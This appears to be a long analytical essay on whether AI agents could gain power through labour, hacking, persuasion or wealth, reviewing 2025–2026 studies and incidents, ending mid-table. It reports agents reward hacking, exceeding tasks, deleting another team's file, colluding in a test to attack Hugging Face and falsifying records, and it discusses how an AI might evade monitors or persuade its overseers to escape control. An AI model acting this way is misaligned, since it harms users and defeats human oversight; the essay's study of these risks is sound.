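An AI tool acts only when someone makes a request, whereas an agent keeps working towards its goal and can respond when something changes. This difference matters more as the supply of AI labour grows, because directing labour takes work. Suppose AI could supply the labour of 200 million full-time workers, which is within Li and Bye's range, and one person using tools could direct the labour of ten. Directing all of it would then take 20 million people. Agents remove most of this limit because they can do the directing too.

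An agent can also fit each step to the final goal. Grace notes that a tool working on one part of a problem may not take that goal into account. If a traveller going to a conference asks a tool for the cheapest hotel, it may pick one that is two hours away. An agent that knows about the conference can avoid this.

New AI agents are also very easy to make. In Grace's account, the number of actors who have their own aims and think enough to change much could, until now, grow only as fast as people had children. But a company can start another copy of an AI agent whenever it has spare computing power.

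The copies may then work together. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. They ran on several models, so many were copies of one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

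### Why build agents?

AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* gives three reasons to expect goal-directed systems: some will be economically valuable, training may produce others by accident, and slightly goal-directed systems may become more so. The economic reason is the simplest, since a company that buys a tool must also pay someone to use it, while an agent can do that person's work too. But AI Impacts expects people to overestimate how often they need an agent.

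The third reason is that a system with inconsistent preferences has an incentive to make them consistent, which might turn it into a *utility maximiser*, a system that always does whatever scores best on a single measure of outcomes. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It could pay for a series of trades and end up with the fruit it started with. Grace doubts that fixing such inconsistencies reliably produces a utility maximiser. If the system decides to value oranges and pears equally, for example, its preferences still run in a circle.

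*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that such false steps hardly matter. A system that can modify itself quickly will take many steps and stop only when it finds no more inconsistencies to fix. If it is cleverer than people, they will not find any either. The reply concedes that the outcome may differ if AI develops slowly and many imperfect agents build their successors. Buyers who want trustworthy and reliable systems might then favour ones that are less like agents.

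### Superintelligence as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the main alternative to a world of powerful agents. Drexler argues that people want AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. When people want a new service, AI systems can help develop it. AI could thus speed up AI research, and eventually perform every kind of task at a superintelligent level, without any one system improving itself and pursuing broad goals of its own.

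In one of his examples, Drexler argues that nobody would organise cancer research by telling a superintelligent agent to find a cure, as people do in a familiar warning about AI where the agent kidnaps people to experiment on. He expects some systems to model cells, others to plan experiments, and others to criticise the plans. Physicians, reviewers and regulators would keep their present roles, because overseeing the research is part of the job.

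Drexler accepts that some agents will be useful, and counts agents with limited tasks among the services. But he warns that the same services would make it easier to build an agent with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and he thinks someone will probably build one unless others prevent it. He also warns that interacting services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

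Developments since 2025 partly support this picture. Companies sell agents that carry out customers' tasks, much as Drexler described. But he expected developers to build broad abilities by combining specialised parts, whereas one general-purpose language model can now both answer questions and work through long tasks as an agent. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later retrospective, extends the idea to such models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

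Giving AI limited tasks has also turned out to be a weaker safeguard than Drexler hoped. He wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In OpenAI's July test, each agent had a narrow exercise to complete and, as far as METR could tell, no aim of world domination. Hundreds of them still attacked another company in their effort to pass.

### People with tools

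An AI agent's advantage over people may be much smaller if those people have equally good AI tools. In Grace's example, an agent that made pictures would have been much faster than any artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than someone using the AI image generators of late 2022. If agents have only a small advantage, they will gain power slowly, and governments could offset that advantage, for example by subsidising human involvement.

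Using a tool takes some extra effort, but Grace thinks this matters mainly for small, quick tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money at the supermarket, where few people bother with a calculator, but has no advantage when buying a house, because everyone will take a minute to do the sums properly. Similarly, people with tools might keep up with agents in advanced science but fall behind in fast-moving situations.

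*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that progress would not wait for human brains if AI systems could reason a hundred times faster. The delay would depend on how often a person had to approve the work. Suppose an agent takes one minute per step and a person takes ten minutes per review. A project of 100 steps would take 100 minutes without review, 110 with a single review at the end, and 1,100 with a review after every step.

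A company that insisted on approving every step would therefore lose badly to a rival that did not, but it would lose little by approving only the overall plan. This fits Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy. He expects competition to push people to let AI control missile defences and fast financial trading, where a delay can mean defeat. Strategy allows more time. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes very fast responses. Drexler argues that if an AI system can make excellent strategic decisions, it can instead suggest excellent options and let people choose.

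This would keep the final choice in human hands, but whoever draws up a list of options has some control over the result. A minister who chooses among three plans from one AI system may never hear of a fourth. Drexler's answer is to get proposals and criticism from several independent systems, but that protects the minister only if the systems do not share the same faults.

### Trust and weaker agents

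Employers may also avoid agents they do not trust. Grace argues that an agent with slightly wrong goals does the job less well, and that even an agent with the right goals is a risk if nobody can verify them. Suppose an agent does $100 worth of work on each task but has a 0.6% chance of causing $20,000 of damage. The expected damage is $120 per task, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not use the agent.

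But if half the damage falls on other people, the company expects to pay only $60 and make $40 per task, while society as a whole loses $20. Grace accepts this point and expects the market to produce more agency than is good for society, though not necessarily a very high degree of it.

The most useful systems may be only weakly goal-directed. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so or trying to buy the house next door. A more sophisticated system might plan and forecast for Walmart. It would behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but would not manipulate everyone's brains to increase sales.

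Such systems are less convincing for goals that nobody knows how to achieve. A system with fixed responses can tidy a house because its designers know what tidying involves. A system that cures a new disease has to find steps that its designers did not foresee, and some of those steps might involve acquiring money or influence. People are likely to want AI for these difficult goals, so weak agents may take over much of the routine work without removing the demand for stronger ones.

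### How often do agents disobey?

Several groups now measure how often agents depart from what people want. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results.

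Even at the lowest rate, a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

The cheating is often rather ordinary. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent ignored other people's interests and had permission to do more than the job required, but it gained no money, computing power or allies.

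Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. Strict warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

Records of what agents do outside these tests are less systematic. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, agents both exceeded their task and used some deception. In none of the 44 did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence. METR judged that agents were far from being able to keep an unauthorised operation running if people made a serious effort to shut it down. However, the list depends largely on what companies chose to publish. In the July incident, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the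 records it examined.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers many more cases, with 3,607 reports from users. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI system sorted them into categories. About 43% involve overeagerness, where the agent did more than the user wanted. Fewer than 7% involve unauthorised access, and fewer than 1% involve an agent modifying itself.

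None of these figures measures how often agents seek power. Gray Swan counts attempts to complete a task dishonestly, and an agent whose only goal is to pass has no further use for power once it has passed. The July incident is more worrying because the agents acquired unauthorised access and helpers along the way, as instrumental convergence predicts. But METR found no sign of a longer-term plan behind the attack. Low rates do not rule out power-seeking, since an agent that recognised it was being tested could behave well until the test ended.

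Some people see small acts of cheating as a warning, a view expressed in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence that cheating carries over from one task to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a teammate cheat successfully also cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not. These results are far from showing that an agent that cheats on a programming test would try to take control of a company.

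### How much labour would serve unintended aims?

Grace points out that the danger depends on both the total amount of AI labour and how much of it serves AI systems' own goals. Suppose AI supplies the labour of 200 million workers, agents do half of it, and 1% of the agents' work serves aims that nobody intended. That 1% would equal the labour of a million workers. Both shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured either.

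These million workers may not all want the same thing. Suppose each pushes for or against some change, such as giving AI systems more legal rights, and is equally likely to push either way. If there are N workers and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the typical size of the net push, measured in workers, is:

√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that they act independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they all push the same way.

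| Correlation between agents | Typical net push from a million workers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 workers |
| 0.0001 | About 10,000 workers |
| 0.01 | About 100,000 workers |
| 1 | 1,000,000 workers |

Copies of one model have the same training, so their unintended aims are probably correlated, and even a very small correlation makes a big difference. Aims can also spread between agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents cheated when they had seen no one else's work, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

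Conflicting goals among AI agents do not always protect people. A hundred thieves who each steal for themselves have conflicting aims, but their victims still lose what is stolen. If agents with different goals all want money or computers, they may compete over who gets them while people lose them anyway.

On the other hand, the remaining 99% of the agents' work could help stop the million workers with unintended aims. If 1% of that work went into monitoring, it would nearly match the work of those million. The monitors would have to be independent of the agents they watched, and the agents would have to heed them. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the same cheat.

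### Why haven't companies taken over?

Grace's comparison between AI and companies covers their goals as well as their abilities. It is hard to give a company exactly the right goal. For example, a company that only pursues more revenue may serve its owners for a time and then harm society, but people generally keep the damage under control.

Companies usually stay within limits partly because, as Carlsmith points out, human values guide them. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or leave, and they need a society that people can live in. A company of AI agents might have no one inside who would object. Even human employees do not always keep a company within those limits. The British East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858.

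A company cannot double its output overnight by doubling its staff, because each new employee needs training, has personal interests and must coordinate with colleagues. Copies of an AI agent don't need that training because they already know what the original knows, but they still have to coordinate. In the July incident, one agent directed much of the group's work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it, directly or through others. The same agent reported "too many duplicate efforts", a coordination problem that companies also have.

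The comparison with companies therefore does not refute Grace's claim about AI agents. Laws, competitors and governments have usually restrained companies, but whether they would restrain AI agents depends on whether the agents can grow and act faster than institutions can respond, and on whether other AI systems help enforce the rules.

### Is this the main channel?

Calling cognitive labour the main channel is slightly misleading, because it is an input to routes such as earning money, persuading people and breaking into computers, rather than a separate route to power. Trading takes a lot of thinking, so if AI agents became powerful through it, that would not count against Grace's view.

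The real challenge to the claim comes from ways of gaining power that depend little on the amount of labour, such as a single destructive invention. More labour may still help to find one. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand attempts will almost certainly fail, but a million have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the invention needs an idea that only a much better mind could have, a million ordinary workers may never find it.

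Physical force is another. A side with more factories, weapons and robots may win even if its opponent does far more thinking.

The third is authority that people grant. A government could give even a mediocre AI system legal control of a budget, just as a child can inherit a throne before learning to read. This authority differs from power gained through labour. If half of the AI labour disappeared, agents that had become powerful by outworking everyone else would lose much of their advantage, but an AI system with legal control of a budget would still have that control.

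In practice, however, authority and labour are hard to separate. An agent can accomplish little until someone gives it an account, a budget or access to other people's files, and the more useful it is, the more of these it is likely to get. The agent that deleted another team's file could do so only because someone had given it permission to delete files.

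## Could AI gain power by breaking into computers or persuading people?

An AI agent without permission to use an account or file could try to break in, or to persuade someone who has permission. Both methods suit software because they require no body and little money. *Superintelligence 8* describes hacking and social manipulation as the two superpowers on Bostrom's list that could help an AI escape human control.

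### What would control of computers be worth?

Someone who breaks into a network can gain several kinds of resources, but most of them are easy to lose again.

| What the intruder gains | What the owner can do about it |
|---|---|
| Money | Ask banks to freeze or reverse the payments |
| Computing power | Disconnect the machines |
| Continued access | Repair the flaw and replace passwords and keys |
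| Leverage, such as a threat to shut down a hospital's computers | Restore the systems from backups |
| Information | Very little, though the information may go out of date |

An AI could use stolen computing power to run more copies of itself. Li and Bye's estimates imply one to five agents per chip, so 10,000 chips would run 10,000 to 50,000 copies. But a cloud company would probably notice that 10,000 of its chips had stopped working for its customers.

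Even if an AI soon loses access to each network it breaks into, it could still control many at once if breaking in is easy. Suppose it controls 1,000 networks, and each day the owners find it in 2% of them and remove it. Without new break-ins, it would have about 130 left after 100 days. To keep 1,000, it would have to break into 20 new networks a day. This calculation assumes that owners act separately. If many of the networks share a flaw, one repair from the software's maker can shut the AI out of all of them.

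### How good are AI systems at breaking in?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, uses simulated company networks called *cyber ranges* to measure how well models can break into computers. A model receives a goal, such as taking control of the research department's computers, and has to work out the steps itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

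The institute also uses smaller ranges with weak defences, and a set of short tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the scores on the short tasks.

| Test | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level short tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones (weakly defended network) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
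| | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (undefended network) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (well-defended network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed attempts |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model that succeeds in all 12 attempts could still fail a thirteenth, since one with a success rate of only 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. But progress has been very fast. No model had completed even The Last Ones before April 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both successful models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

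In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the range had automatic protection but nobody watching for intruders, whereas a real security team would have had many hours to notice something odd. The network was also small, some of its usual protections were off, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict what the public can do with these models. On the other hand,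 it did not test how much better the models would do with a bigger budget or help from a skilled person.

AI systems have also broken into real computers. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods. These break-ins are evidence that AI can gain access, but not that it can keep it once people respond. METR judged that people could still shut down such an operation. It made that judgement before the Zero Energy results, but those results don't contradict it.

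### Could one discovery open many systems?

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, protects so many systems that a single weakness could expose a large share of them. It is therefore a good test case for whether one clever idea could do more than a lot of ordinary hacking.

AI systems began to find such weaknesses in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a new digital signature method and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

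On 30 November, Anthropic published results on *lattice cryptography*, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, unreleased Claude models found these results. The main result was a new attack, for use on a quantum computer, whose difficulty grows much more slowly than expected as the underlying mathematical problem gets larger.

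As a simplified example, suppose an attack on a problem of size n takes 2^n steps. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then multiplies the attacker's work by 2^256, which puts the attack out of reach. But if the attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same doubling multiplies the work by only 2^17, or about 131,000. The work required by the new attack grows more like the second formula, although the actual numbers are far larger.

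The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attack would need far more than 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions of these standards. Older attacks need much less computation, though still an impractical amount. The panel expects the new attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever become practical. NIST (2026) also remained confident in its standards.

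Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026), but urged organisations to move faster to the new standards, which do not share these weaknesses.

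The companies have not named the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the government's advice that one common type, 256-bit elliptic curves, is probably broken or much weaker than people thought, though the advice does not confirm this.

Someone who found a practical weakness of this kind and kept it secret might be able to use it for years. Before these discoveries, US government agencies had until 2035 to finish replacing their old cryptography, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Even a quick replacement would protect only future messages, not the encrypted data that spies have already collected in the hope of reading it later.

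However, two companies made their discoveries independently within a few months, so anyone who had kept such a discovery secret might not have been the only one to have it for long. Anthropic and OpenAI also responded quickly and now plan to replace their own cryptography by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule. CIRG recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that their owners can replace a method quickly. Both steps reduce how much anyone can gain from a single discovery.

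The companies' researchers also decided whom to tell about the discoveries. To gain power from such a discovery, an AI system would have had to hide it from its testers and find a way to use it.

### Do defenders with equally good AI cancel the gain?

Finding flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to check a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

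Equally good AI does not always leave the two sides where they started. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, an attacker and a defender each independently find a share f of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is then, on average:

1,000 × f × (1 − f)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
|---|---|
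| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 |

In this model, better AI on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If both sides use the same AI and tend to find the same flaws, the attacker has fewer left to use. But even 10 remaining flaws may be enough, since an attacker may need only one.

The defender must also install the repairs, which is often the slower part. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks AI currently helps attackers more for this reason. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that it is easy for an attacker's AI to check whether an attack has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Success is harder for a defender's AI to check, and it works on systems that people are using. A bad repair can shut down a company just as an attack can, so someone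 has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

Recent attacks support this view. In September 2026, software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, and attacks had not risen comparably. But by late November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made it faster and cheaper to exploit weaknesses that organisations had neglected, and none of the attacks used a new kind of weakness.

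Defenders may do better if they get the best AI first. AISI estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading models at cyber tasks, although the gap may have grown since the big advances of spring 2026. Defenders can find many flaws in a few months, but many organisations take longer than that to install the fixes.

Hacking could quickly give an AI, or people who use one, a lot of money, information and computing power. Keeping control of many systems after their owners noticed would be much harder, and nobody has shown that AI can do it. The most lasting gains would probably be stolen secrets and whatever the intruder did with the money and computing power before losing access. Simple precautions, such as keeping the most dangerous equipment off the internet, limit even those gains.

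### How far can a conversation move people?

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The ratings of people who talked to the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved about 12 points more than those of a control group.

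The experiments also compared ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for leading companies' models |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
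| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Picking the best replies made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so the owners of the largest models may have little persuasive advantage over everyone else. Models became more persuasive mainly by putting more facts, or apparent facts, into the conversation. The changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

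A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
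| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without these limits | About 13–14 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. So its advantage came from how much thinking and writing it could do in a few minutes rather than from deeper insight into people. This fits Grace's view that the quantity of cognitive labour is what matters. It also means a human campaigner who lets an AI write the messages can have the same advantage.

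AI can also change what people do. In another of the experiments, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The results depend on what AI is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent evidence that a chatbot using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, persuaded people better than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. Advertisements also reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

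### Agreement is not obedience

A 12-point shift might mean that someone's agreement with a policy rises from 45 to 57 out of 100. That person now leans towards the policy but may not vote differently, and the shift would not make them willing to take orders from the AI.

Effects on voting bear more directly on political power. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes experiments in three countries in which short conversations with AI changed which candidates people preferred. Part of the effect lasted for more than a month. The experiments measured preferences rather than votes in a real election, where people also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side.

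As a rough calculation, if a campaign's AI talked to a tenth of all voters, and one in 25 of them switched from the rival candidate and stayed switched until election day, 0.4% of all voters would have switched. That would change the gap between the candidates by 0.8 percentage points, which would decide a very close election but not affect the result of most others. Much of the effect might disappear if the rival campaign used an equally good AI. Even if the AI did change the result, the winning candidate would hold the office rather than the AI.

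An AI trying to escape human control would need people to do something harder than vote, such as give it a password at the risk of losing their jobs, but it would need only a few of them. Suppose one person in a thousand would help. If the AI asked a million people, a thousand would agree and 999,000 would refuse. If only 1% of those who refused reported the request, the authorities would receive almost 10,000 reports. Recruitment on this scale would not stay secret for long unless the AI could tell in advance who was likely to agree.

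### Does persuasion last, and can people learn to resist it?

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a shift of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 after five to ten months.

Repeated conversations could sustain a larger effect. Suppose each one moves a person by e points and a share r of the effect remains by the time of the next. After many conversations, the effect just after each one approaches:

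e / (1 − r)

If each conversation shifts a person's view by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, monthly conversations would eventually hold that view about 7 to 17 points from where it started. The effect would last as long as the conversations continued, but it would not keep growing. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which no experiment described here has tested.

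People may well become harder to persuade. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mentions two relevant psychological theories. According to the *persuasion knowledge model*, people learn to recognise attempts to influence them and adjust their responses. According to *inoculation* theory, exposure to a weak form of an argument helps people resist a stronger one later. LeCun also hopes that people's own AI assistants will filter out manipulation.

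These results also don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy or giving money to a children's charity is usually not against one's interests in the sense they mean.

But these reasons for reassurance are weaker when persuasion comes from an assistant that someone already trusts. People are wary of a salesperson because they know what the salesperson wants. They have much less reason to suspect an assistant that has given them good advice about work, health and money for years. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. The experiments tested conversations that lasted minutes, so they do not measure how persuasive an assistant could be after years of earning someone's trust.

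They also may not show the full effect of personal tailoring, because the models were given at most a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political views. An assistant that had read years of someone's messages would have much more information, including whom they trust and what they fear. It might then be able to identify the one person in a thousand who would help.

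Scale gives defenders an advantage too. If one model advises 100 million people and pushes them all slightly in the same direction, individual users may not notice. But researchers can ask copies of the model the same question thousands of times and compare the answers, which they could not do with 100 million human advisers. This method works less well if the model can recognise the test, or if it tries to influence only a few chosen people.

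AI persuasion is therefore already strong enough to matter to political campaigns and charities, but its measured effects mostly fade, and rivals can use it too. The evidence gives little reason to think AI could persuade a whole population to obey it. An AI seeking power would gain most from persuading the few people who test it and can switch it off. They talk to it often, and it may know a lot about them. Their employers could protect them without much extra work by requiring a second person, who has never talked to the system, to approve any decision to give it more access.

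## Could AI systems earn and keep wealth of their own?

An AI could also gain influence by earning money, without breaking in anywhere or deceiving anyone. It would do valuable work, receive pay for it, keep the pay, invest it, and use the growing sum to hire lobbyists or buy companies, for example.

At present, AI systems don't keep the money they earn, because customers pay whoever owns or runs the system. Grace objects to the gradual branch of the argument on these grounds, since an AI without wages or property has nothing to reinvest.

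An AI that isn't paid for its work might still gain a little influence through it. In Grace's example, an AI that writes advertisements could word them so that they also slightly further its own aims.

### The owners gain first

As long as AI systems cannot keep their earnings, the people who own them and the computers they run on gain first. Economists divide income between labour, meaning human work, and *capital*, which includes machines, buildings, software and the money that buys them. AI lets capital do work that only people could do before, which tends to move income from workers to owners.

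Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year, pays $60 million in wages and leaves $40 million for its owners. AI then takes over half the work at a tenth of the cost. Wages fall to $30 million, the AI costs $3 million, the owners get $67 million, and the AI itself receives nothing.

If rival firms buy the same AI and cut their prices, customers will get much of the owners' extra $27 million. Governments can also tax the owners. Workers who do the tasks that AI cannot do may earn more, because each hour of their work supports more output. The shift towards capital is therefore most worrying if AI can do almost every job more cheaply than people, because most people could then earn little from their work.

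Money might also buy more than it does now. A billionaire who wants a brilliant engineering team has to recognise talented people and persuade them to join, and often fails. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. An AI as good as a great engineer would have no rival job offers, and anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies. Workers would lose a source of power that does not depend on wealth, because a strike achieves little if machines can do their jobs.

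All this could concentrate power in a few people without giving AI systems any. But it would also leave more of the world's wealth with owners who rely on AI to run their businesses.

### Four ways to keep the money

There are at least four ways an AI could get past the break in the chain.

| Route | What the AI would have | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The law lets AI systems own property | Ownership | Legislators |
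| A person or company holds assets for the AI | Use of the assets | The holder |
| Owners let the AI manage their money | Control within the owners' limits | The owners |
| The AI steals or defrauds | Possession until someone notices | Banks, police and courts |

Legal ownership would be the most secure way for an AI system to hold wealth. Companies can already own property, so legislators could create a similar legal status for AI systems.

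People already hold assets for AI systems on a tiny scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, one employee let her agent buy itself a present for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, which the company keeps in its office on Claude's behalf. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a larger case, in which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, leased a café in Stockholm. It gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run the café, though Mona keeps control only as long as Andon Labs allows it.

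Managing other people's money could matter much more than owning wealth, because the sums are larger and the law would not have to change. An investment fund can take its money back from an AI manager at any time, but if the AI earns much better returns than anyone else could, the fund would lose those higher returns. The AI might then control the money for years without owning any of it.

### Running a business

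Who keeps an AI's earnings matters only if the AI can make money. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests models by having them run a simulated vending machine, partly to measure whether they can acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed badly, for example because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule.

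Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. If the best models' results keep improving by $822 a month, they would take almost five more years to reach that, though AI progress often does not follow a straight line.

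Newer models do not always do better. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in the vending-machine test in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report. The model recognised that it was being tested and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed small orders and so missed out on wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a business it believed was real.

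AI systems have struggled more with real businesses than with simulated ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a version of Claude called Claudius. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, then largely eliminated the loss-making weeks.

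Claudius still needed a lot of help. People stocked the shelves and checked each purchase before it went through. A second AI, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds. Both AIs were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

In the latest test, the models had no such help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave each of three models five businesses to start, each with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The models chose what to sell and could create more agents to assist them. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 businesses lost money.

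| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
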